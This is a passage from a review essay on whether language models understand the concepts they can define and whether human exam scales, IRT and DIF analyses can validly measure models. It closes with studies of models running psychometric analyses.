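| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

(The overall figure in the last column also includes two small OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini.)

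These error rates are high for concepts that the models had just defined correctly. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly identifies the word as not rhyming.

The published figures for classification and self-contradiction are twice those in the table because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that 1 means no better than guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the results look worse and makes them harder to read. The post halves the figures in every column, but the paper describes the doubling only for tasks where guessing would succeed half the time, and generation and editing are not such tasks. The post's figure of 20% for those two tasks is therefore probably too low.

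Its other, more serious objection is that students can and do memorize definitions without being able to apply them, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues write that "we have faith" in people who can define a haiku clearly, but they didn't test any such people. They do give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is convincing for the rhyme, but less so for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated payoffs, or for a story that shows two biases while avoiding a third, because plenty of people who understand the concepts would make mistakes on those.

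The team also tried stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Even then, models weren't much more likely to get all of the next ten classification questions right. That is a demanding standard, though, since someone who gets each question right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

The argument depends on how models' mistakes compare with people's, and there is little evidence on that. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) reports that models told to reason like beginners produced explanations that were too smooth and coherent, and overestimated how often real learners would succeed. This shows that models are poor at imitating beginners, but the mistakes they make when they are not imitating anyone could still resemble people's.

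### Is the problem inconsistency?

A model might fail to use a concept because its idea of the concept is consistent but slightly wrong, or because it has no stable idea of it. Mancoridis and colleagues concluded that the second problem, incoherence, plays a large part. This is plausible for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves about what was an example of a concept nearly a third of the time. But it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 got half of the editing tasks wrong, because R1 almost never contradicted itself.

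The formal argument is also limited by its assumption that each test taker has one interpretation $f$ that labels every string. A model that labels a text an example on one occasion and a non-example on another has no such function, so there is no clear answer to whether its interpretation equals $f^*$. The same problem arises for people who change their minds.

Mancoridis and colleagues also took MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly, had the model write and answer related questions, and then had it grade those answers. Some of the answers were deliberately wrong. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. Across all models, about 31% of grades differed from the expected grade. The researchers consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve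 its own errors. But the true rate could be lower, because the 31% includes careless slips and badly worded questions, which aren't necessarily misunderstandings.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), by the same lead author, is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with themselves averaged 0.89 when they judged a single example they had written, 0.67 for a non-example and 0.60 for a list of examples. So newer models still contradict themselves, though not very often on single examples.

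GPT-4o, one of the ten models, did nearly perfectly on several of these tests, although it had been the least coherent model in 2025. The two results don't conflict, because the concepts and prompts were different. But they suggest that a coherence score depends heavily on the test and isn't a fixed property of a model.

A model that always misapplies a concept in the same way will pass every test of consistency, so coherence doesn't show that a model is right, either. Mancoridis and Hitzig also looked at medical cases in which physicians had confirmed that models make particular mistakes. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. This finding effectively rests on ten data points, because the pattern appears only when comparing models with each other. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict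 mistakes on it.

### The same gap elsewhere

*CORE* (2025) also found that models that had just failed a mathematics exercise could usually still describe the concept behind it accurately. The researchers only asked for descriptions after a failure, so we can't tell from this how often a good description goes with a right answer.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. On one set of short stories, models were much better at recognizing what a character knew than at predicting or judging the character's behavior. The gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points across models. Help in the prompt and further training each closed part of it. If a hint is enough to produce the right answer, the model had the knowledge but didn't use it.

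*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points out that people, too, don't always apply a rule they know, and that how well they solve logic problems depends strongly on what the problems are about. This makes the contrast central to the keystone argument less sharp. The gap between defining a concept and applying it may well be larger in models, as even the LessWrong critic suspects, but nobody can say how much larger without human scores on the same tasks.

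### What went wrong in o1-preview's third answer?

The rater item looks like a clear case of a potemkin, because o1-preview gave four definitions that Zhong and colleagues accepted and then made a selection that they marked wrong. This result can be interpreted in at least three ways.

Zhong and colleagues thought the model didn't understand how the concepts are connected. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) makes this plausible. It concludes that models know software engineering terms well but have only a superficial grasp of how they relate, and that they sometimes reject correct definitions because they make false connections. The researchers proposed this theory after their results contradicted an earlier one, so it still needs to be tested separately.

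It is also possible that the model was following a different convention than the answer key. Both conventions are used outside psychometrics too. *Audio Video Verbal Analysis (AVVA) for Capturing Classroom Dialogues* (2026) groups the statistics as o1-preview did, and *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) groups them as the answer key does.

The remaining interpretation is the potemkin one, that the model had the right definition but failed to apply it. The printed answer gives little support for this, because each of the four decisions follows from the definition printed beside it. For example, the model defined alpha as an index for test items and then left it out. GPT-4o's poem, by contrast, broke a rule that GPT-4o had just stated.

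Another problem is that the item is about interrater reliability, but the definitions that Zhong and colleagues accepted are of the four statistics. The model described interrater reliability itself only in its closing summary, where it used the broad sense. That description is wrong under the textbook's narrow sense, so the model never passed the keystone. If we accept the broad sense, the model was correct to include nominal agreement and kappa. Either way, those two choices are not potemkins. Only the treatment of alpha might be one, because the model defined alpha correctly but apparently didn't allow for raters taking the place of items.

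So the most likely explanation is a mixture, with a different convention behind the two extra choices and a missing link behind the omission of alpha. Follow-up questions could test this. The table shows what each reading predicts, taken on its own:

| Follow-up | Missing link | Different convention | Failure to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do interrater agreement and interrater reliability differ? | blurs the two | explains the narrow sense and notes that usage varies | gives the textbook's distinction |
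| The original item, with the textbook's definitions stated in it | still leaves out alpha | chooses ICC and alpha | still includes nominal agreement or kappa |
| One marker is always a point harsher. What would alpha show if the markers replaced the items? | says alpha can't be used for markers | says it would be high, despite the lack of agreement | explains alpha correctly, then misjudges this case |

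The second follow-up is probably the most useful, because it removes the disagreement about words. A wrong answer would still need careful interpretation, since models sometimes ignore a definition they have been given. In *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other recent models got 71% to 86% of the items of this kind right. The percentages imply only seven such items, so each model missed one or two.

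It would also help to ask the original question many times. A model that follows a convention should make the same choice nearly every time. Gu and colleagues print an o1-preview answer that leaves out nominal agreement. If the same model gave both answers, it didn't follow its convention very consistently.

### What would count as understanding?

People who agree about all these results can still disagree about whether a model understands reliability, because they mean different things by the word.

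Some people take understanding a concept to mean being able to use it reliably across many tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues take an extreme version of this view, in which the correct interpretation must be right about every string. No human expert meets that standard for interrater reliability, a concept experts disagree about. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reviews work on how people's concepts differ and describes marked differences in what the same concept means to different people. A single correct interpretation, $f^*$, is therefore realistic for a mathematical formula but doubtful for much of the social sciences.

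A more practical version of the question is how reliably the model uses the concept. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gave models visual puzzles in which they had to infer a rule from examples and apply it to ten new cases. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one case in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Testing it on only one case per puzzle would give a badly wrong estimate of how many rules it had mastered.

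But the result is partly encouraging. The model got 63% of the cases right overall. If those successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten cases in only about 1% of the puzzles, so it seems to have grasped some rules properly and others partly or not at all.

On this view an exam is direct evidence of understanding, because each item samples how the model uses a concept, and the evidence gets stronger as the items become more varied. The measurement quiz is weak mainly because it tests each concept once and in one way. No item requires a model to invent an example of unreliable marking or to find the mistake in someone else's calculation.

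Others think understanding requires an internal model of the subject. An internal model of reliability might represent true scores and errors separately and track how each changes as the test gets longer. Researchers look for such structure by training simple programs, called probes, to detect concepts in a language model's internal activity.

*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models represent spatial concepts, such as distance, with how they answer questions about them. Most of the models represented the concepts in a form that carried over to new instances, but the models answered yes-or-no questions about the concepts inconsistently. Giving them measurements and an explicit threshold for distance didn't improve their answers. A model can apparently have a usable representation of a concept and still not use it well when answering questions.

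An exam is only indirect evidence of an internal model, since recall can produce the same answers. Unfamiliar questions are more informative, but success on them wouldn't show what the internal model looks like. Failure wouldn't rule out an internal model either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* notes that people also reason less well than we would expect if they relied on tidy models of the world.

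Finally, some philosophers hold that no behavior is enough to show understanding. In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are perfect, but Searle argued that the person doesn't understand them. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes a related position, describing language models' output as statistical inference that imitates the form of an explanation.

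Some of that paper's arguments are about performance, such as the claim that models may fall back on shallow matching when an analogy puzzle is really new. Exams can test such claims, and results from better models can disprove them. The philosophical claim is different, because if two test takers could give identical answers to every possible question while only one of them understood, no exam could tell them apart. Someone who holds this view can still use exam results to predict which statistic a model will choose for the next set of essays, because that prediction is only about behavior.

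## Can a model's score be read on a scale built for people?

Zhong and colleagues placed o1-preview at or beyond the level of a first-year graduate student, which is a position on a scale built for people. Reports that give a model an IQ or a percentile on an entrance exam use the same kind of scale. They all assume that the exam works the same way on models as on people. Psychometricians have methods for checking this kind of assumption, because they face the same problem whenever they give a test developed in one country to people in another.

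### How a test gets its scale

A score of 70% means little until we know how hard the items were and who usually gets them right. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2024) describes how test makers find out. Experts define the construct and write and review the items. The test makers then try the items on a sample of the people the test is meant for. They fit a measurement model, usually from item response theory (IRT), to the answers and drop items that don't distinguish stronger from weaker test takers. They give the remaining items to a larger representative sample and convert the results to a convenient scale, often with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

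Building such a scale takes many test-takers. TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, tested pupils in 56 countries and regions in 2011, typically with a random sample of about 4,000 pupils from 150 schools in each.

The ability scale in IRT has no natural zero, so test makers have to choose one. They often use the average ability of the people in the sample, with the standard deviation as the unit. As Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, an ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above that group's average. The same answers would get a lower number on a scale based on a stronger group.

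### Two items, one total

In the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. A person of ability 0 has a probability of $e^2/(1+e^2) = 0.88$ of answering an easy item (difficulty −2) correctly, and 0.12 for a hard item (difficulty +2).

The probability that she gets the easy item right and the hard one wrong is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.78. The probability of the reverse is 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.014. Both patterns give a total score of 1.

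The first is about 55 times as likely as the second, and this ratio is the same at every ability $\theta$, because $\theta$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(\text{easy right, hard wrong})}{P(\text{easy wrong, hard right})} = \frac{e^{\theta+2}}{e^{\theta-2}} = e^4 \approx 55$$

The two test takers have equal totals, so the Rasch model gives them the same estimated ability, 0. It uses the pattern of their answers only to judge whether the model fits. Someone who solves the hard item and misses the easy one may have been lucky on the first and careless on the second. But she may also have learned the advanced material without the basics, in which case no single number describes her well, and someone with the same total may have different abilities.

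Equal totals can also reflect different abilities when people take different items, since one right out of two is a better result on a hard pair than on an easy pair. IRT corrects for this. Fang and colleagues seem to confuse this case with one where everyone answers the same items when they write that two right answers on hard items show more proficiency than one on an easy item and one on a hard item. That isn't true in the Rasch model if everyone answered the same items. In the three-parameter model, which allows for guessing, the person who missed the easy item would get a lower estimate if the items were otherwise alike, because her right answers on the hard items are more likely to be guesses under that model.

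For a language model, the item difficulties may also be wrong. If the items that are easy for people are hard for models, and vice versa, we should expect an average model to get the "easy" items wrong and the "hard" ones right.

### What has to be the same

The usual formal definition of measurement invariance comes from a 1993 paper by the psychometrician William Meredith. Let $X$ be the answers, $\xi$ the construct and $g$ the group a test taker belongs to. The test is invariant if

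$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

for every level $y$ and every group, where $F$ is the distribution of the answers. Once we know how much of the construct someone has, knowing the group tells us nothing more about how she will answer.

To test this, researchers often assume that the score on item $i$ rises in a straight line with the construct:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

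The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected score when $\xi$ is 0. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the score rises for each unit of the construct, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. Researchers estimate these values separately in each group and compare them. How much they can conclude depends on which ones match:

| Level of invariance | What is equal in both groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items belong to which construct | saying that the test has the same general structure |
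| Metric | also the loadings | comparing differences within one group with differences within the other, and comparing correlations with other things |
| Scalar, or strong | also the intercepts | comparing the groups' averages |
| Strict | also the error variances | treating equal scores as equally precise evidence in both groups |

Suppose markers grade an essay on reliability out of 10, and $\xi$ is the ability the mark is meant to measure. The expected mark is $3 + \xi$ for students and $5 + \xi$ for models, because markers reward fluent writing. The loading on $\xi$ is 1 for both groups, so a one-point gap between two models reflects the same difference in ability as a one-point gap between two students. But a student with an expected mark of 7 has a $\xi$ of 4, while a model with the same expected mark has a $\xi$ of only 2. If the loading for models were 0.5 instead of 1, the gaps would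 not be comparable either.

For items scored right or wrong, a curve such as the Rasch model's replaces the straight line. Invariance then means that a person and a language model of equal ability have the same chance of getting each item right. An item on which their chances differ shows differential item functioning (DIF).

### The case against human tests

In *Position*, a paper whose subtitle begins "Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests", Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attack on using human tests. They argue that treating a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait is an ontological error, meaning a mistake about what exists. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot was dead.

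A model's score on a scale built for people might lose its meaning for two reasons. First, the test makers estimated the factor loadings on people, so those loadings may not apply to a model. Second, the construct itself may not exist in models, or may take a different form. Psychologists defined personality, for example, by how people differ in thinking, feeling and behaving, and it is unclear what would correspond to that in a language model.

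Human-like scores don't show that a scale built for people works for a model, because a program that ignored the questions could also get such scores. On a personality questionnaire with a five-point scale and equal numbers of normal and reverse-worded statements, a test taker who always chooses "agree a little" gets 4 on the normal statements and 2 on the reversed ones, an average of 3. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this test taker would look like a fairly typical person.

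Sühr and colleagues compared how strongly the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" loaded on open-mindedness for people and for GPT-4. The loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. The squared loading is the share of the variance in the answers that the trait explains, about 36% for people and 6% for GPT-4.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because 100 runs of one model are not 100 test takers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) make the general point in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries can reduce noise but don't add independent respondents. If GPT-4 has one fixed level of open-mindedness, its runs differ only by noise, and we should expect a low loading even from an item that measures the trait perfectly. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times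 would probably produce similarly low loadings. Sühr and colleagues had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied, which fits this explanation.

They acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and report that other ways of creating variation, such as giving it different personas, didn't produce invariance either. Other evidence doesn't depend on loadings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points. Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable even in places where the five-trait structure fitted very badly.

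Sühr and colleagues respond to the opposing view that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that rankings of models often stay the same when researchers rebuild a test from scratch, even though the scores change. Sühr and colleagues accept this as a good reason to use benchmarks for ranking, but reply that the rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and language models have learned from very different material, so a model that beats a group of students on one test may lose to them on the next.

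### Does the argument apply to knowledge?

Sühr and colleagues intend their criticism of giving models human tests to cover exams, including the SAT and the GRE, two American admission tests. But their worked example is personality testing, where no answer is right or wrong and a score has meaning only through how it relates to other answers and to behavior. Questions on the measurement quiz have right answers, such as 0.82, that are the same for a person and a model.

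If a model gets 18 of 20 items right and the average student gets 14 under the same conditions, the model did better on those items, whether or not invariance holds. But concluding that the model knows more reliability theory than the average student, and will also do better on other items, requires assuming invariance. Among students, skills tend to occur together, so one item can stand in for many. This is close to the main argument for why short exams work for people.

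The worry about the construct is much weaker for knowledge than for personality, because experts can describe what reliability theory contains without mentioning how people differ in their knowledge of it. The worry about the items' properties remains. Kelly's item probably separates students who know how many standard errors go with 95% confidence from those who don't. Almost every recent language model has that fact available, so the item would do little to distinguish them. Its loading could be high for students and near zero for models, even though the right answer is the same for both.

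One way around the problem is to treat the score as an estimate of how much of a defined body of material the model gets right, for example "gets about 90% of first-year reliability items right". This requires a good sample of items but no human population, though it gives up the comparison with a student that most readers find interesting.

Not even Sühr and colleagues' own test is possible for the three quiz items, because Zhong and colleagues published no students' answers.

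### The case for learning from human testing

Zhuang and colleagues' paper has nearly the opposite subtitle, "AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans". They want researchers to use adaptive testing instead of averaging over thousands of items. If a model fails an item of difficulty 0.8 and passes one of 0.6, its ability probably lies in between, so there is little point in giving it much harder items. They cite work in which 100 well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's score on the whole of MMLU.

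They also see item analysis as a way to find mistakes. In a popular reading benchmark, the item that weak models got right most often relative to strong ones asked why demand for rentals had decreased, but its answer was about an increase in demand for better housing. Such a mismatch is easy to overlook among thousands of items, but calculating each item's discrimination makes it stand out.

The two position papers disagree less than their subtitles suggest. Zhuang and colleagues mostly recommend using the methods of human testing, with question difficulties estimated from models' own answers. Sühr and colleagues object to using human tests with human difficulties, and want new tests built for models on the same principles. They differ mainly in how confident they are. An ability estimated from models' answers is relative to a population of models, which is small, changes every few months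 and consists largely of closely related models. Takayama and Shimizu found systematic shifts in estimated ability between the records of two public leaderboards that used different procedures. A single ability also described models' answers much better in some subjects than in others. One component accounted for about 64% of the variation in answers in high school psychology, but only 26% in abstract algebra.

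Fang and colleagues use a human scale in their method, PATCH. They gave GPT-4 with Vision and Google's Gemini-Pro-Vision the 88 released items from the 2011 TIMSS mathematics test for eighth grade. They kept the item difficulties estimated from pupils and calculated the abilities that best fit the models' answers. GPT-4 scored above the average of every country and region. Its lead over South Korea, in second place, was statistically clear when they compared percentages of right answers, but on the IRT scale the two confidence intervals overlapped.

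This is better than comparing a model with whichever people are available, because the human scores come from a random sample. But a model that matches South Korea's average only matches a typical South Korean pupil, and many pupils would still score higher. The intervals for the models are also probably too narrow, because Fang and colleagues ran each model with eleven slightly different sets of instructions and combined the results as if they were independent, although the model answered the same items each time.

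The larger issue is that PATCH assumes invariance without testing it. Fang and colleagues write that using tests validated only on people is "debatable", since models may reach their answers differently, but that such tests are still better than benchmarks nobody has validated. The second point seems right about the quality of the items, but it does little to justify a model's position on the scale, which depends on the items having the same relative difficulty for models as for pupils.

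*PISA-Bench* (2025) places models on the scale of PISA, another international school test, and describes the result as approximate because few of the items have published difficulties. It limits ability estimates to between −3 and 3, or roughly 200 to 800 PISA points. In the Rasch model, a perfect score has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely. The limit would therefore give a language model that got everything right a score of about 800, however easy the items were. This matters more now that leading models get most school questions right.

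Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious proposal in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They want one scale for each ability, based on the whole world's population. An item's level is $L = -\log_B p$, where $p$ is the share of all people who would get it right and $B$ is a base estimated for each ability. If $B$ were 10, an item that one person in a hundred can solve would be at level 2. No test has sampled the whole world, so they describe a known sample to a language model and ask it to estimate $p$ for everyone. They tested this by predicting a full sample's results from its subgroups and report low errors for the best versions, but nobody can check the estimates for the whole world in the same way.

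Romero and colleagues also answer the objection that difficulty works differently in people and machines. They write that the errors of both are correlated "provided we find a good proxy of difficulty", and cite simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. This is plausible for addition, where longer numbers are harder for nearly everyone. Exam items vary in many ways, so researchers have to compare the actual answers of people and models.

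### Do models find the same items hard?

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared the answers of 18 models of up to 72 billion parameters with people's. They used 549 reading, history and economics items from an American school assessment and 504 reading items for learners of English, all with published data on how people had answered. They recorded the probability each model gave to each of the four options, averaged over four orders of the options, rather than only the letter it chose. The larger models put far too much probability on one option, so the researchers evened out the probabilities until they matched people's answers as closely as possible. They fitted this adjustment on the same items they used for the comparison, so the results are a best case.

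The first check used classical test theory. If an item is easy for people, a human-like model should give the right answer a high probability. On the easiest set of English reading items, the correlations between people's success rates and the models' probabilities ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Even at 0.56, a model's probabilities account for less than a third of the variance in difficulty. Most other sets gave weaker or less consistent results.

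For the second check, Säuberli and colleagues treated each model as a single student of average ability and used IRT to predict that student's chance of answering each item correctly. Real students' success rates matched these predictions almost perfectly. The models' probabilities seldom did, and on some fourth-grade history items the correlation was negative, meaning the models' probabilities tended to be higher on items that children found harder.

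The models' wrong answers matched people's even less well. Very few models did better than a baseline that gave every wrong option the same probability. The models mostly did not favor the wrong options that people tended to choose, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

The models in the study are small by current standards, couldn't see pictures and had to answer without intermediate steps. Säuberli and colleagues were asking a different question, whether models could replace students in trying out new items. Their result still matters for human scales, because if the order of difficulty differs between models and people, a model's estimated ability depends on which items are on the test.

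A related approach is to examine the pattern of a test taker's answers. One simple statistic counts the pairs of items in which someone got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. The unlikely pattern in the Rasch example above contains one such pair. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) reports four statistics of this kind for a high-school chemistry test and part of a university entrance exam. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all had more irregular patterns than students on both tests, by all four statistics. The chatbots also differed from one another, so there may be no single pattern for models on which to build a scale.

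Ken Hanson and Ben Sorenson found a more extreme case with an older version of ChatGPT. According to Florida State University (FSU), the model sometimes got every easier question on a chemistry exam wrong and every hard one right. A Rasch scale would give it the same ability as a student with the same total, which would describe neither its strengths nor its weaknesses well.

People's answers don't always fit the scale either. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports that on a scale of computer skills, 38% of the human records and 43% of those from a language model were more predictable than the Rasch model allows. For mobile-device skills, the figures were 37% and 53%.

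### Which items favor whom?

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested single items for DIF, with 931 students on the same 22-item chemistry test and more than 4,800 applicants on a 40-item section of the entrance exam. They ran six chatbots 20 times each, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5. Their main method is a regression:

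$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{right}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (R \times G)$$

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of the odds. $R$ is the number of other items the test taker got right, which stands in for ability, and $G$ is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If $\beta_2$ isn't zero, one group has an advantage on the item when scores on the rest of the test are equal. If $\beta_3$ isn't zero, that advantage changes with ability. The researchers flagged an item when the difference was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

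They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam items. As a check, they replaced the chatbots with random students 50 times. With students in place of chatbots, the method flagged nothing on the entrance exam and only a few items on the chemistry test, mainly three that poorly separated stronger from weaker students. One of those three is also among the 10 chemistry items flagged for the chatbots, so nine is a safer count.

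The chemistry results are a good example of similar totals from different strengths. Averaging the published results for each item gives 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, which looks like a close match. On single items the gaps are enormous:

| Chemistry item | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

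Across all 22 items, the correlation between the students' and the chatbots' success rates is about −0.07, so knowing which items students found hard would have been almost no help in predicting which ones the chatbots would miss. The correlation might be higher for today's leading models or for an all-text test, since the chatbot figures combine older and newer models and both tests include pictures.

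Two chemistry experts looked for reasons why the flagged items favored either the chatbots or people. The chatbots did relatively well on items designed around common misconceptions, such as the belief that table salt is made of atoms instead of ions. They did relatively badly on diagrams and some multi-step calculations. These explanations are sensible, but the experts knew which side each item favored and didn't examine the unflagged items for comparison.

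Zeinfeld and colleagues also tried an older method, Mantel–Haenszel, which compares people and chatbots within bands of similar scores. It flagged all 20 of the items that the regression flagged, but with the advantage on the opposite side each time. The researchers concluded that the methods disagreed and rejected Mantel–Haenszel as too noisy, but noise wouldn't reverse all 20 results. More likely, somebody switched the labels for one method, probably Mantel–Haenszel, which has the chatbots ahead on item 6. If so, the two methods agree much better than the researchers thought.

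The small number of test takers is a more serious limitation. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) puts the usual requirement at hundreds or even thousands of people in each group. Zeinfeld and colleagues had 120 sets of answers from only six chatbots, so it is uncertain whether a seventh would show the same differences.

A flagged item isn't necessarily unfair. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* notes that it may reveal a real difference in one part of the subject. If reading diagrams is part of knowing chemistry, the chatbots' failures on diagrams are gaps in their knowledge, and removing those items would overstate what they know. If it isn't, keeping those items would understate it. The statistics can't show whether diagrams should count, because that depends on what the test's makers want to measure.

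Another limitation of DIF analysis, especially important for language models, is that it detects only items that stand out from the rest, because it compares test takers who did equally well on the other items. Suppose a chatbot had seen the whole exam in training and this raised its chances on every item by a similar amount. Its score on the other items would rise too, so the regression would match it with stronger students and no item would look unusual. Zeinfeld and colleagues mention leaked items as a possible reason for the newer chatbots' very high scores, but their method could not distinguish such an even advantage from real ability.

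## Does an exam score predict performance in psychometric work?

When a testing company hires a graduate with good marks in measurement theory, it assumes that she will also be good at tasks the exam left out, such as noticing that a data file records missing answers as 99 or telling a client that a test is too short for its purpose. The assumption is reasonable because students usually acquire knowledge and skill together. Someone who can explain reliability has probably also calculated it from real data and had a teacher correct her mistakes.

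To check whether an exam predicts performance, psychometricians compare its scores with a later measure of how well people do the work, such as supervisors' ratings. They call this measure a criterion. If people with higher scores tend to do better work, that is criterion evidence for using the exam to predict performance.

Such evidence about students is a weak guide to language models, which learned the subject differently. A model may define a statistic perfectly but misapply it to a messy data file, or it may get a formula wrong in an exam but do the same analysis correctly with statistical software. To find out whether exam scores predict performance, researchers have to observe models doing psychometric work.

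### Running analyses

Koçak (2025), in *Examination of ChatGPT's Performance as a Data Analysis Tool*, tested ChatGPT-4o on exploratory factor analysis, in which researchers don't decide beforehand how many underlying variables (factors) to look for. Koçak simulated 300 datasets, so the right answers were known. Each had 225 respondents and 10 items. A third of the datasets had one factor, a third had two uncorrelated factors and a third had two factors that correlated at 0.50. ChatGPT analyzed every dataset twice, a week apart, and Koçak ran the same analyses in the statistical programming language R.

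R and ChatGPT gave almost identical results. For the one-factor data, the share of variance explained was 39.90% in R and in both ChatGPT runs, and the factor loadings agreed to two decimal places. But ChatGPT sometimes skipped a dataset or a step because it misread the prompt.

This is weaker evidence that the model can calculate than it seems, because ChatGPT writes a Python program and runs it, so established software does the arithmetic. The study shows that the model could turn a clear request into working code. That is useful, but the request already specified which statistics to calculate and which rules to apply.

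Koçak also warns about bias in the number of factors when the data have more than one. However, R showed the same bias, which came from the rules themselves. One of them, for example, keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single item would. (The paper contradicts itself about where the bias arose. The results section describes the estimates for two unrelated factors as accurate, and the discussion calls them biased.)

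Koçak concludes that people should stay involved in decisions that depend on theory, such as whether to keep an item that loads on two factors. This is sensible advice, but Koçak never asked ChatGPT to make such a decision, so the study provides no evidence of how well the model would make one.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Psychometric Simulation Studies in R* comes closer to testing judgement. It tested ChatGPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on writing complete programs for two published simulation studies. Most of them did well on the first study, which was on factor analysis. Their programs had more fundamental problems on the second, which used item response trees, a method that treats an answer as the outcome of several smaller decisions. Expert reviewers rated the code's structure higher than the parts that estimated the statistical models.

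The reviewers also missed some errors, which the researchers found only when they compared the programs' output with the published results. Most of the models had resorted to methods that ran without error messages but were wrong. For example, some code used simple imputation, which fills each gap in the data with a plausible value, where the task called for a method that accounts for the uncertainty. If a fifth of the scores are missing at random and a program replaces them all with the average, the variance falls by about a fifth, and any reliability calculated from it will be wrong.

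Some psychometricians already use models for this kind of coding. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), an IRT study of AI coding agents, used analysis code that Claude helped write, and its author then checked every analysis and number. The simulation study suggests that such checks should include comparing the output with a known result, since reading the code isn't enough.

The largest recent test of models as data analysts covers social science in general. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and text of 180 published studies. The model worked as an agent, able to write and run code by itself, and re-estimated one main effect from each study five times. It produced usable estimates for 169 studies.

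The model reached the original conclusion in 80% of those studies, but it knew the claim in advance, and a program that endorsed every claim would presumably have scored close to 100%. Reproducing the effect size is a harder test. The model's average estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in 24% of studies, and within 0.20 in half. Some of the misses are weak evidence about the model, because for some studies only data from a later replication were available.

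Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the model with human analysts on 82 of the studies. The model came within 0.05 of the published effect in 40% of these, and the humans did in 28%. At the looser tolerance the rates were nearly equal, at 65% and 66%. But the humans could choose any defensible analysis, while the model was told to test the paper's claim, so this doesn't show that the model was the better analyst. Removing the methods section didn't change the model's success rate. Perhaps the model could work out a reasonable analysis without that section, or perhaps it made little use of the section when it had it.

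### Writing test items

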